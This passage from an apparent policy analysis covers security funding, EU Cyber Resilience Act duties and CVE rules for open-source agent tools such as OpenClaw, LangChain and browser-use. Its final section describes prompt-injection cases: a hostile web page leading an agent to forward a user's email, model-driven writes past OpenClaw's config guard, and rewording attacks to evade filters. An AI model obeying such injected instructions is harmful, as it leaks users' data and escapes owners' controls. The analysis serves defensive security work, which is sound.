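Playwright, the browser tool that OpenClaw uses, is closer to the cutoff. Ecosyste.ms' *playwright*, also an older snapshot, lists slightly more downloads for the Python edition, 9 million a month, but only 4,026 dependent repositories. Those figures placed it in the top 0.2% on both measures, a group of at least 1,000 packages. Playwright's JavaScript edition on npm could qualify separately.

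The ranking suits libraries better than finished programs. People install OpenClaw to use it, and few developers build packages that require it, so the ranking, which is based partly on dependents, would understate its importance. Small tool servers, which GitHub's fund is also likely to miss, would rank even lower.

Lightwell might cover some browser tools through Red Hat's existing work. A Red Hat list of Python libraries includes browser-use, the free library from the start-up Browser Use. If Red Hat builds its own copy, it could presumably patch it for customers without waiting for the start-up. But the list does not show that Lightwell covers the library, and people who install it from PyPI would still need a fix from Browser Use.

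### The maintainer of last resort

If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" and publish fixes itself. LangChain and Playwright have active teams, so neither would need this. Small agent projects are the most likely to lose their maintainers, but they are also the least likely to count as critical. The promise would probably help agent software most by covering the old, shared packages it depends on.

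The promise has nevertheless drawn the sharpest objection to Akrites. Eli Schwartz, a developer for the Linux distribution Gentoo, had heard that Akrites would step in whenever a project fixed flaws too slowly. In a passage that Yves-Alexis (2026) quotes on oss-security, he predicts that the Linux Foundation will "fork your project" (make its own copy) and name itself the new maintainer. He contrasts this with the financial support that volunteers have lacked for 20 years. Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that the promise applies only when a package has no active maintainer.

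That answers the rumour, but Pipping (2026) pointed out the same day that somebody still has to decide how many weeks without a fix, or without any activity, make a maintainer inactive. Greg KH (2026), the Linux kernel maintainer who supported the March grants, suggested that Akrites might use Nesbitt's method. As far as is known, Akrites has not officially adopted it.

Nesbitt calls a repository dead if its owner has archived it, or if outsiders reported problems or proposed changes in the past year and nobody with the authority to act responded. He classifies repositories with no activity as unknown, because nobody has tested whether the maintainer would respond. When he repeated the exercise in November, Nesbitt (2026) found 722 dead repositories among 6,106 critical ones, or about 12%, and 133 published advisories for which no fixed version existed. A maintainer of last resort could do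 the most good in these cases.

His figures also show why the decision needs care. Of the 1,086 repositories in the unknown category in May, 189 received an outside request over the next six months. Maintainers were active in 111 of those and absent from 78, so if Akrites had treated silence as abandonment, it would have been wrong about most of them. Even among the 713 repositories given the stricter label of dead in May, 47 were active again by November. One was rack-proxy, a Ruby package whose original author resumed work, often using an AI coding agent, and released a version with stronger security in July.

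Before taking over an inactive package, Akrites could offer its author an engineer and some AI credits, which would cost less than a takeover and offend fewer people. Nesbitt counted 421 revived repositories across all his categories, and a new person had taken on the work in only six. He thinks that coding agents made old backlogs small enough to clear, and that the people who already knew the code were best placed to check the results.

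Bachmeyer (2026) accepts that companies may pay a team to maintain patched copies, as Linux distributions already do. But he calls it hostile for Akrites to appoint itself "maintainer of last resort" for everyone. He also recalls the attack on the compression tool xz-utils, in which someone using the name Jia Tan became a co-maintainer after a campaign of complaints that the project was neglected. Volunteers have learned to distrust strangers who say a project needs a new owner. Akrites is a public organisation with named staff, which should reassure them somewhat, but a published test for whether a project is inactive and a way to appeal would reassure them more.

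Another participant in the discussion, Demi Marie Obenour, explains that companies want such a team because they need a guarantee that somebody will fix a flaw within a set time. A lone maintainer might refuse to sign a contract with that guarantee even for a large fee, and one person cannot be available every day of the year. This seems right, and grants to individual maintainers cannot meet that need.

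Even if nobody contests a takeover, the fix might not reach users. On most language registries, a package name belongs to the account that registered it. Nesbitt found 1,414 dead or dormant packages with only one account able to publish. If that account's owner is gone, Akrites can repair the code but cannot publish the fix under the old name. Registries could grant Akrites emergency access, and it has connections to two of them through GitHub, which owns npm, and Sonatype, which maintains Maven Central, the main Java registry. But anyone able to publish under thousands of other people's package names would be a very attractive target for attackers. In the longer term, Robinson plans to find each retired project a permanent steward, which would limit how long Akrites needed such access.

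### Paying members and unpaid maintainers

The companies that pay for Akrites also have a say in whose problems it treats as urgent. Only one founding member, the Rust Foundation, represents an open-source community. The others are companies, most of which sell software or security services. Rebecca Rumbul, who runs the Rust Foundation, said the foundation joined because Akrites promised maintainers money, full-time support and proper coordination. But one seat among about 20 gives open-source communities little representation, and volunteers without a foundation have even less.

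Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained the XML library libxml2, complained about this kind of arrangement before Akrites existed. According to Socket's *libxml2 maintainer ends embargoed vulnerability reports*, he tried to join OpenSSF through his one-man company and learned he first needed a Linux Foundation membership costing at least $10,000 a year. He called the organisations "very exclusive clubs" and said coordinated disclosure mainly helps large technology companies while maintainers do the work for free.

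Akrites can reply that maintainers keep control of their code and do not have to join or pay to receive its patches. This answers the objection about cost but not the one about members' influence. If members choose which packages to scan, they will choose the ones they run. A maintainer can reject a patch from Akrites, but may find it hard to do so if their employer or largest donor is a member.

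Some users may also get fixes before others. The signatories promise to help critical infrastructure operators install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws, which would be hard without warning some operators in advance. Athena rebuilds affected software in hardened form before the public learns of the flaw, so whoever can use those rebuilds has protection that other users lack.

Defenders of early access worry, as the Erlang foundation did in the Cowboy dispute, that publishing a fix reveals the flaw. Giving a power company a few days' head start could prevent serious harm. Linux distributions already receive fixes early, but they use the time to prepare updates for all their users, whereas a bank would use it to protect itself. Poireault reports that benefits differ between Akrites tiers but doesn't list them. If Premier members can see fixes before Associate members, Akrites would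 be selling earlier protection to those who pay more. A rule that bases early access on public need, regardless of what an operator pays, would largely answer this objection.

### One target, or several

The open letter warns that every extra holder of a secret makes a leak more likely. But a central team collects secrets about many projects, so a thief who broke into it would get far more than they could from any single company. The team would also include up to 200 engineers on loan from competing employers, any of whom could leak something.

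Akrites plans to limit this risk with the audit and break-in test, and with standard labels showing who may see each piece of information. Robinson also prefers open-weight AI models, such as the Chinese model Kimi, which a team can run on its own machines. He worries that sending details of an unpatched flaw to a commercial service could expose them. Two leading sellers of such services are among Akrites' founders, but his preference means that Akrites may use their models less in its own analysis than their membership suggests.

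The precautions are sensible, but they cannot stop outsiders from finding the same flaw. Robinson says outsiders may now find a flaw only hours after a public model first does, so embargoes may fail even without a leak. A central team therefore has to work quickly as well as secretly. If it holds back a report for weeks while members discuss the patch, maintainers would be better off getting a clumsy one on the first day.

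The Department of Defense is a partner in Gold Eagle, and military agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret for their own use. Maintainers outside the United States may therefore hesitate to share unpatched flaws with Gold Eagle. Robinson wants Akrites to be a neutral international body and has briefed officials in Europe, Japan and elsewhere. He is also in talks with the US government about Gold Eagle, and Akrites's neutrality will depend partly on what it agrees to share with Gold Eagle and when.

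The most practical objection is that these schemes overlap. SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* noted that Akrites was announced less than two weeks after Athena. Poireault counts at least five private schemes within about two months, including one for financial companies and another from NVIDIA. Chainguard leads Athena and helped found Akrites. Red Hat and IBM run Lightwell and also belong to Akrites. Two schemes could easily handle the same flaw, and the maintainer could then receive two confirmed reports with different patches.

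When a member of oss-security raised the risk of parallel processes, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied that Akrites and the distributions' private list work at different stages, and Perron agreed. The list gets involved only after a project has confirmed and fixed a flaw, so it can work alongside Akrites. But this does not resolve the overlap with Athena, which, like Akrites, collects findings, removes duplicates and writes patches. To keep their central promise, Akrites and Athena would need to check each new report against the other's records before either contacted a maintainer.

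Membership is voluntary, so a company can leave when its budget shrinks or its priorities change. A company can also decline to join, build a profitable product on LangChain or Playwright, and still use every fix the members paid for.

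## The case for legal duties on companies that sell or build on the tools

A legal duty would bind a company that sells or builds on these tools whether or not it joined a voluntary scheme. The argument for such a duty is that the company is best placed to deal with flaws. Volunteers offer their code under licences such as OpenClaw's MIT licence, which disclaims any warranty. A traveller who books a hotel through an assistant cannot inspect that code and has no practical way to tell whether the framework was built carefully. The company that sells the assistant chose the components, employs engineers who could check them, and can spread the cost over its customers.

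Competition discourages companies that sell or build on these tools from doing security work, since their rivals get every fix for free. A law that makes all of them do the work removes most of that disadvantage.

The European Union has already passed a law that creates such duties, the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). It covers almost any software or hardware that connects to a device or network and is supplied commercially in the EU. According to its preamble, the law is needed because products have too many security flaws and get too few updates, and because buyers lack the information to choose safer ones. The act has no separate category for agent frameworks, so they fall under the general rules.

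### Manufacturers, stewards and everyone else

Most of the duties fall on manufacturers, meaning people or companies that develop a product, or have it developed, and market it under their own name. The product can be free, as long as they supply it in the course of a commercial activity. That can include using a free program to sell other services or requiring personal data as a condition of use.

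An open-source software steward has much lighter duties. A steward is an organisation, not an individual, that gives sustained support to particular open-source software meant for commercial use and keeps it viable without selling it. The act does not cover individuals who publish free code without making money from it, or people who contribute to projects that others control. Hosting code, as GitHub and PyPI do, does not by itself bring anyone under the act.

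On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on how it interprets these terms. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), whoever publishes an open-source project and controls its releases is responsible for it. Under the guidance, a donation link does not make a project commercial, even if the donations exceed its costs, and neither does a separate offer of paid support.

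The act's preamble is stricter than the guidance, because it lists donations that exceed costs and support priced above cost as possible signs of commercial activity. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the difference. The guidance is not legally binding, as cyberresilienceact.eu's independent guide, *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, notes, but national authorities will probably follow it.

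### What manufacturers have to do

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had a legal duty to report any flaw in their products that attackers are known to have used. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. For severe incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into a release, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notice.

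Each report goes through a single online platform to ENISA and to a national response team, which normally passes it to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is available. For software that anyone can download, that could be all 27 countries. The Akrites signatories' worry about leaks applies here too, but the act lets the team that first receives a report delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances, including when the flaw is still under coordinated disclosure.

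The reporting duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw, so companies don't have to report the thousands of flaws that AI scanners have found until somebody exploits them. But it covers products that were on sale before the deadline, including ones that the rest of the act doesn't cover.

The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027, and no amendment appears to have moved that date. From then on, a manufacturer may not ship a product with known exploitable flaws, and the default settings must be secure. Most projects in the Ada Logics audit had dependencies with known vulnerabilities. A company that built a product on one of those projects would have to update the dependencies or show that attackers could not exploit the flaws. A company selling a product based on OpenClaw would probably also have to justify letting tools run directly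 on the customer's computer, as OpenClaw's main session does by default.

Manufacturers must also exercise "due diligence" over their components, including free ones whose developers have no duties. The preamble suggests checking for the CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity), reviewing the component's update history, searching a vulnerability database or running extra tests. Stewards may not use the CE mark, so most agent tools will fail that check. A database search takes little effort but misses unrecorded flaws. The amount of checking should match the risk, and a framework that can read a customer's email surely calls for more than a search.

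If a manufacturer finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainer, fix the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written. This is the closest the act comes to making companies support upstream maintainers. It doesn't require companies to pay anyone, and maintainers still have to review the reports and fixes they receive. It could also add to the many duplicate reports maintainers already get, since 200 companies that find the same flaw in LangChain would each have to report it.

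The Commission has left some room to avoid this. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomes a change that lets manufacturers use established disclosure processes instead of a prescribed format. A company might therefore be able to meet its duty by reporting through a shared team such as Akrites, which would merge the 200 reports into one.

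The hardest duty for makers of agent products may be the support period. They must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. OpenClaw's slower release line goes back only to the last completed month, so a company that builds on it must either keep moving its customers to new versions or pay someone to patch an old one for years. The act allows a manufacturer to fix only the latest version if customers can upgrade at no extra cost, so most will probably do that.

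Constant upgrades also create a legal problem, because an update that changes a product's purpose or raises its risk can count as a "substantial modification". The law then treats the updated product as new and requires a new assessment. A security fix normally doesn't count, but letting an agent make payments might well, if the manufacturer did not foresee it in the original risk assessment.

Most manufacturers may assess their own products. Browsers are on a list of "important" products with stricter procedures, but makers of open-source browsers can still assess their own if they publish the technical documentation. Including a browser in a product does not put the whole product on the list. A library that drives Chromium is therefore probably not an important product, but a modified browser that a company distributes for agents might be.

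A manufacturer that breaks the main rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €600 million, so a company with €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million. Micro and small enterprises face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

Stewards face no fines, according to the European Commission. The exemption as the EU first published it cites the wrong range of paragraphs and, read literally, does not cover the largest fine. The Commission's statement makes it clear enough that the exemption was meant to cover all fines.

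### Four owners under the act

These are the likely results for a volunteer, a start-up, a foundation and a bank that builds an agent on the work of all three:

| Who and what | Likely status | Main duties | Fines under the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's free framework | Outside the act | None | No |
| Start-up's free library | Steward, or manufacturer if the library serves to sell other services | Light or full | Only as a manufacturer |
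| Start-up's paid hosted browser | Usually outside the act | Those in cloud-security law, if the company is large enough | No |
| Foundation's framework | Steward | Security policy, cooperation, some reporting | No |
| Bank's agent, in an app for customers | Manufacturer | Full | Yes |
| Bank's agent, for staff only | Outside the act | Those in banking law | No |

The volunteer is the easiest case, because under the Commission's guidance even one who also sells a paid version has duties only for that version. But if a volunteer sets up a company, perhaps to receive grants, the company is an organisation and could count as a steward. That would be an odd result, since people often set up companies to limit their legal exposure, but a mild one because stewards don't face fines.

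The start-up, which resembles Browser Use, is the least certain case. Orrick reports that a company with free and paid versions of the same software has a steward's duties for the free one. But a hosted browser is a separate service rather than a paid version of the library, and using free software to make money from other services can turn the software into a commercial product. The start-up has a good argument for being a steward if the library works equally well with any browser, but it looks more like a manufacturer if some functions need the hosted service.

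The act usually doesn't cover the hosted browser, because customers use it remotely, unless it is a necessary part of a product they install. A separate EU law on network security, NIS2, covers cloud services, but generally only those of medium-sized and larger companies. A start-up with 20 employees and modest revenue could therefore charge for every hour of agent browsing while owing no more than a steward's duties. That is a serious gap in a law meant to place the cost on those who profit. The Cybersecurity Coalition, by contrast, complains that some larger cloud services will be subject to both laws.

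OpenClaw's foundation fits the definition of a steward well because it pays a full-time team and companies such as Microsoft build products on its software. Its donations should not make it a manufacturer, because the act treats non-profit development as non-commercial if all earnings after costs go to non-profit aims. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* counts the Linux, Apache and Eclipse foundations as stewards.

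A steward must write a security policy that covers how its developers handle flaws, and must cooperate with authorities on request. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides to developers and, to the extent that it takes part in development, exploited flaws. It is unclear when stewards must start reporting. Article 24, which extends the duty to them, applies from December 2027. Only Article 14, which addresses manufacturers, took effect earlier. But ENISA's factsheet describes the reporting platform as a tool for both manufacturers and stewards and gives no later date for stewards, so a cautious foundation would report now.

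It can also be hard to say who the steward is. Several companies lend OpenClaw security staff. Lending a maintainer probably doesn't amount to keeping a project viable, but the Coalition objects that the final guidance does not exempt incidental support. MCP has its legal home and its budget with different bodies, so more than one could qualify as its steward. According to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a white paper by an open-source working group lists the choice of supervising authority in complex cases as another open question. An American foundation with users in every EU country may be such a case.

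Whether the bank is a manufacturer under the act depends on how people reach its agent. If only employees use it, the bank has not supplied a product to anyone. If the agent is part of an app that customers download, the bank is a manufacturer, even if the app is free, because the app serves a paid business. If customers use the same agent on the bank's website, the agent is generally a service outside the act.

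For the app, the bank must check the volunteer's framework, the start-up's library and the foundation's tools, and handle flaws in all of them. It is not responsible for whether each component complies with the act on its own. The bank's servers count as part of the product if the app needs them to perform a function. The start-up's hosted browser probably doesn't count, because the start-up designed it independently. The bank would have to address the browser's risks in its risk assessment and its contract with the start-up. Banks also have to follow DORA, an EU law on digital resilience in finance. The Commission has said only that it may explain later how the two laws fit together.

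### Compensation for damage

The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities fine a company, but a customer who suffers harm needs a different law to claim compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect, even without proof of fault. Failing to provide security updates can count as a defect.

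The directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that software. The directive fits the argument for legal duties more closely than the Cyber Resilience Act does, because an injured customer can claim from the seller even if a hobbyist wrote the faulty code.

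But businesses cannot claim under the directive, and individuals can claim only for injury, damaged property, or lost data that they did not use for work. A person may have a claim if a hijacked agent deletes their family photos, but they would normally need other laws if it sends their savings to a thief or leaks their email, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. Stolen money and leaked information are the most likely harms from an agent with access to accounts, so the directive will probably change less for agents than for cars or medical devices.

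### The reach of US law

The United States has no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act, and no federal or state law appears to set security requirements specifically for agent frameworks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose security practices are unfair or whose promises are deceptive. That could include a start-up that advertised a safe browser and neglected it, but the commission can usually act only after harm or a false claim, and it could not act against a volunteer. Federal agencies can also write security terms into their contracts. California's security law for connected devices covers only physical devices. State privacy laws can require companies to protect the personal data they hold, and bank regulators expect banks to manage the risks from their suppliers. Both put pressure on the bank in the example but little on the upstream projects.

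Laws on frontier models, such as California's SB 53, have a different target. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and deals with catastrophic risks from those models. OpenClaw, Playwright and Browser Use's library connect to models that other organisations trained. OpenAI and Anthropic have duties under SB 53 as model developers, but those duties do not generally extend to fixing flaws in the open-source tools the companies support.

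The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to the products a company supplies in the EU, wherever its engineers work. It is therefore the strictest product-security law for many American companies.

### Departures, paperwork and enforcement

Critics fear that the act will drive open-source work out of Europe or stop people from doing it. Taylor Wessing's *Cyber security and open source software in products with digital elements* makes the general point that developers may stop contributing if they risk liability for what others do with their code. The act largely addresses this concern by exempting contributors and unpaid individuals. Moving abroad would also make little difference, because a manufacturer that still supplied European customers would have the same duties. OpenClaw began with an Austrian developer and now belongs to an American foundation, but there is no sign that the act was the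 reason.

The concern is stronger for foundations. The Open Source Initiative, with the Eclipse and Apache foundations, warned that setting up and running a steward in Europe could be too hard. In its June 2026 "Tech Sovereignty" package, the European Commission promised a toolkit for new stewards and a study of a single set of EU rules for foundations. It also proposed a fund for maintaining essential components, as part of a plan to mobilise €2 billion for open source over seven years. These measures are useful, but the toolkit and study do not yet reduce the cost of running a foundation.

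Volunteers also worry about paperwork. In *OSS and the CRA*, Bursell (2025) tells maintainers who wonder whether they are manufacturers or stewards that they "may well be neither". That is correct, but companies can still write to them. A bank that has to check a component will find it easiest to send the maintainer a questionnaire. The act gives the bank no right to an answer, so the maintainer can ignore it, but maintainers who are already behind on vulnerability reports will still have to read the message.

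Voluntary security attestations could reduce this burden. The act lets the Commission set up programmes in which somebody assesses an open-source project once and many manufacturers rely on the result. A manufacturer or public agency may pay for the assessment, so the maintainer doesn't have to. OSI sees selling attestations as a possible source of income for stewards, and the Commission has promised to speed up the programmes. An attestation for a widely used agent framework would be a good early test, although the framework might change so quickly that the assessment soon becomes outdated.

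OSI's European team spent almost all its working hours making sure open-source developers had a voice in the technical standards that will set out how manufacturers can comply, and it considers that effort impossible to repeat for every new law. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that contributors also fear that relying on formal standards shifts influence from developers to large institutions. Under the Commission's July timetable, the last of the general standards is due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties begin. Large companies can prepare from drafts, but that will be harder for a start-up of ten people.

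The last objection is that nobody will enforce the law. Most manufacturers assess themselves, stewards cannot be fined, and the national authorities that supervise them may have little experience of agent software. The reporting duty started early but the provisions on fines did not, so on the act's wording, authorities probably cannot fine a company that fails to report before December 2027. Supporters can reply that manufacturers have to tell affected users as well as authorities, and that customers may punish a company they catch hiding an attack.

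The first months of reporting have not settled the matter. Eight days before the 11 September deadline, *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) noted that the EU's reporting platform was not yet available. The platform was running by 14 September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026), so the EU met the deadline or missed it by no more than three days. No count of reports appears to be public, and it is unknown whether any concerned an agent framework or browser tool.

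Official figures could take until September 2028, the deadline for both ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's review of the platform. ENISA could publish simple totals much sooner, including how many exploited flaws were in open-source components and how long the fixes took, without revealing secrets. Those totals would still depend on what companies choose to report. The act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and a company whose agent obeyed a hostile web page could argue that its software had worked as designed.

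## Whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability, and whose

Such a company would have a point. Suppose the traveller's agent opens a hotel's web page, finds an instruction to forward the traveller's email to a stranger, and does so. The browser displayed the page correctly, the framework ran a tool the traveller had switched on, and the model followed an instruction, as models usually do. The stranger still has the email, though there is no faulty version to report or correct.

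People who want separate reporting rules for agents start from cases like this. Keller argues in *No CVE, no problem* that traditional classifications assume a defect in a product. AI has no internationally adopted counterpart to the CVE system, so reporting is inconsistent and repairs are uneven. Under rules written for agents, a record might name a combination of model, tools and permissions instead of a product and version, and give the share of attempts in which a hostile page took control. A company could then switch off a tool or withdraw a permission without waiting for a patch.

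NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the main reply. It argues that CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", whereas every model is open to hostile input, so a CVE for one model would give its users nothing to fix. NVIDIA says a model deliberately poisoned during training would likely be an exception, because the damage is in one particular file. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in keeping CVEs from being assigned to them. But its argument can be checked by seeing whether the code around the model usually contains something to fix.

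### Ordinary bugs

Most published flaws in agent software support NVIDIA's position. LangGraph, LangChain's library for agents with long tasks, saves an agent's progress so that it can resume later. Two of its storage components could treat an outsider's text as part of a database command, and loading saved progress could run code hidden in the data. Web developers made both kinds of mistake long before agents existed. The newsletter writer afadeev lists the three flaws (CVE-2025-67644, CVE-2026-27022 and CVE-2026-28277) in *What the 2026 agent-framework RCE wave taught us* and reports that all have patches.

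The largest count comes from Safety, a company that sells vulnerability data. Costa, in *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, analysed all 1,352 advisories that GitHub had reviewed for PyPI packages between January and June 2026, leaving out withdrawn ones. Of these, 347 concerned AI tools, a category that includes agent frameworks but also chat interfaces and programs that serve models. These were the most common types of flaw among the 347:

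| Type of flaw | What an attacker can do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 12% |
| Missing authorization | Use a function without the right permission | 12% |
| Insecure direct object reference | Open someone else's record by changing its number | 9% |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server contact addresses closed to outsiders | 9% |
| Missing authentication | Use a function without logging in | 8% |
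| Code injection | Run their own code | 8% |

In GitHub's records, 71% of the AI advisories were rated high or critical, compared with 45% of the rest. Costa attributes this to developers opening these tools to network requests before working out who should be allowed to do what. This failing is serious but familiar, and a patch can correct it.

The totals for single projects are a weaker guide to safety. PraisonAI, an agent framework, had 120 advisories, the chat interface open-webui had 78, and LangChain and its related packages had six. PraisonAI published 38 of its advisories on one day, 18 June, and several follow the same detailed format, which Costa takes as a sign that somebody had audited the code systematically. Every PraisonAI and open-webui advisory lists a fixed version. LangChain's low number might reflect better code, a stricter view of what counts as a flaw, or which projects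 auditors examined in the spring. Even without PraisonAI, AI advisories rose from 16 in January to 47 in June, so attention to that one project does not explain the whole trend.

A more important limit for this dispute is that the count includes only flaws published as advisories, and several projects won't publish one for prompt injection alone. Agent flaws will therefore look ordinary in a database of accepted flaws, whether or not they are. The older CVE record in the Ada Logics audit has a similar limit.

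### Model output and the code that trusts it

In other cases, a prompt injection starts the attack and an ordinary mistake lets it succeed. Semantic Kernel, one of the two projects that Microsoft merged into its Agent Framework, had two flaws of this kind in 2026. The Python version inserted text chosen by the model into code and ran it. In version 1.39.4, Microsoft restricted what that code could contain. The .NET version gave the model a file-copying function that could write outside the sandbox, and Microsoft removed the model's access to it in version 1.71.0. AutoGen Studio, a visual tool for building agents, had a control service that trusted anything on the same computer. An agent's browser runs on that computer, so a hostile page could reach the service through the browser. According to afadeev, Microsoft fixed this in the development code before any affected release reached PyPI.

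In these repairs, Microsoft changed how the surrounding software handled the model's output, and it could state which versions were safe. None of the repairs made a model better at resisting prompt injection.

OpenClaw's advisories describe a similar case. In February, MITRE (2026), the CVE Program's non-profit secretariat, reported that its OpenClaw investigations commonly involved prompt injection, tool use and changes to an agent's configuration. OpenClaw has a guard against this combination. The agent may adjust some settings, but the guard is supposed to stop it from changing those that protect the owner.

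OpenClaw's guard on gateway configuration failed twice in quick succession. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45001* covers versions before 2026.4.20, in which a model under an outsider's control could permanently change protected settings, including the sandbox policy. GitLab's copy of the advisory rates the severity as medium because an outsider could not attack the gateway directly. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) covers the second failure, in versions before 2026.4.23. The guard had relied on a handwritten list of forbidden settings, and developers had added new settings faster than they updated the list. OpenClaw replaced that list with a short list of permitted changes and now rejects everything else.

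This time OpenClaw rated the flaw as high because its security model does not treat the AI model as trusted. The later flaw may have exposed more settings, but the two ratings also suggest that maintainers haven't decided how to score an attack that arrives through the user's own assistant. The question is worth settling because a company can take weeks longer to fix a flaw rated medium than one rated high. Settling it does not require a new kind of identifier.

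### No faulty line of code

The forwarded email is harder to classify, because nothing comparable failed. OpenClaw describes most failures of its software as cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". With browser tools, the message can come from any website. Adversa AI's *Browser Use Desktop Agent Security Risks* cites several studies in which prompt injection succeeded in 46% to 87% of attempts against the browser-use library. Results depend on the model, the task and the defences, so that range doesn't measure a given user's chance of losing data. But even 46% is far too high for a tool that might be signed in to a bank.

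Projects handle such reports in quite different ways. The policies compared here are OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, browser-use's *Reporting Security Issues*, LangChain's rules for researchers, and those of OpenChrome, an open-source project that lets agents control Chrome through MCP.

| Project | Prompt injection alone | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Closed without action | Getting past a policy, a login or the sandbox |
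| LangChain | Out of scope | Using it to exploit a real flaw in the framework's code |
| browser-use | Not mentioned | Not defined |
| OpenChrome | Listed as something it cannot detect or block | A flaw in OpenChrome's own code, presumably |

OpenClaw and LangChain have similar rules, which save maintainers from repeatedly answering reports about the same problem they can't fix. By early December, LangChain had received 190 reports through its disclosure programme and accepted 25, or 13%. Some of the others may still have been waiting for a decision, and LangChain doesn't publish how many of the reports concerned prompt injection. Some of its repositories also contain a threat model, as Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend, so researchers can check it before writing a report.

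browser-use has the vaguest policy and arguably the greatest need for a clear one. It asks for private reports through GitHub and suggests buffer overflows, a kind of memory error, as an example. Python code rarely has that problem. A researcher who makes the library obey a hostile page can't tell whether the company wants to hear about it.

Under OpenClaw's rule, a flaw in its settings guard could count as a vulnerability only because OpenClaw had promised to guard the settings. A framework that let the model change anything would be more dangerous, but a researcher could not show that it had broken a promise. If projects alone decide what counts as a vulnerability, they can reduce their number of vulnerabilities by promising less, which is a good reason to have outside criteria.

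### How far the CVE rules stretch

The existing criteria are broader than these policies. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, a vulnerability can be a set of conditions that permits the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", so nobody has to identify a faulty line of code. A CNA should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and may not base its decision solely on the type of technology, including AI. If it can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign one.

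The word "implicit" matters most for the forwarded email, because hardly any traveller would agree to let a hotel's web page read their messages, even if no document forbids it. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, also lists a precedent, a CVE for a flaw in the GitLab development platform that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private discussion. The entry classifies the flaw under CWE-1427, a weakness class made for prompt injection, and lists three versions with fixes. GitLab could fix the flaw because it controlled the application around the model and could change what the model had access to.

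Other rules narrow what counts as a vulnerability. A way around an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not normally count, so a researcher who rewords an attack until it passes a prompt-injection filter hasn't found a new vulnerability each time. The exception is a method that is fundamentally ineffective. This exception may be relevant to the security firm Adversa AI's finding that command filters failed in 10 of 11 open-source agents, reported in SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

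Some products are vulnerable only because they use another product's functions. If there is a secure way to use those functions, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own identifier. If there is none, all the products share one. Taken literally, the second half of that rule could put every prompt injection in every agent under a single identifier, which would be accurate but useless to anyone running a scanner. The better reading is probably that secure designs exist for particular tasks. For example, an agent that can read web pages but can't send email will not forward email, whatever instructions a page contains. If a framework combines both abilities by default with no check between them, its maintainers chose that design and could change it.

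CNAs should also treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, although they may exempt defaults that are well documented and widely known. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the owner's computer without asking for approval. OpenClaw documents this behavior and calls it intentional, but it may not be widely known among casual users, so two CNAs could reasonably disagree about whether to exempt it.

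Guidance on such cases has been slow to appear. The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the CVE Program, heard in January that a working group was drafting a position on identifiers for AI-related flaws. By October, the board had a draft playbook that covered prompt injection, but no final version appears to be public. The working group had concluded that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. At a forum in July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) focused on using AI to find flaws, and participants reached no clear consensus on wider changes to the program.

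The CVE Program also has a six-month pilot for AI labs to act as numbering authorities. It advises recording the conditions for an attack, such as the configuration, the assumed exposure and the required login. A special record for agents would contain much of the same information. A CVE record could already include a warning that a framework is unsafe when its agent reads public web pages and can send email. Publishing the playbook with worked examples would therefore help more than building a second numbering system that scanners would take years to support.

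### Model, framework and user together

A vulnerability identifier does not settle who must deal with the problem, and each party tends to pass it to another. NVIDIA assigns responsibility for hostile input to the application, LangChain to the developer who builds the application, OpenChrome to the agent, and OpenClaw largely to the person who runs the gateway. That person may be a home user, who is the least able of these parties to judge the risk.

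LangChain's position is fair for a library. Its security documentation tells developers to assume that a model may use any access it has, so a model with a database login that permits deletion may delete data. Only the developer knows whether they are building a recipe search or a payment agent. OpenClaw ships a finished program and chooses what it may do by default. It also publishes a stricter configuration that blocks commands on the host and turns off several groups of tools, and it says this takes 60 seconds to apply. OpenClaw could apply that configuration for new users and let them loosen it. Some would find the assistant much less useful, which is presumably why OpenClaw hasn't done so.

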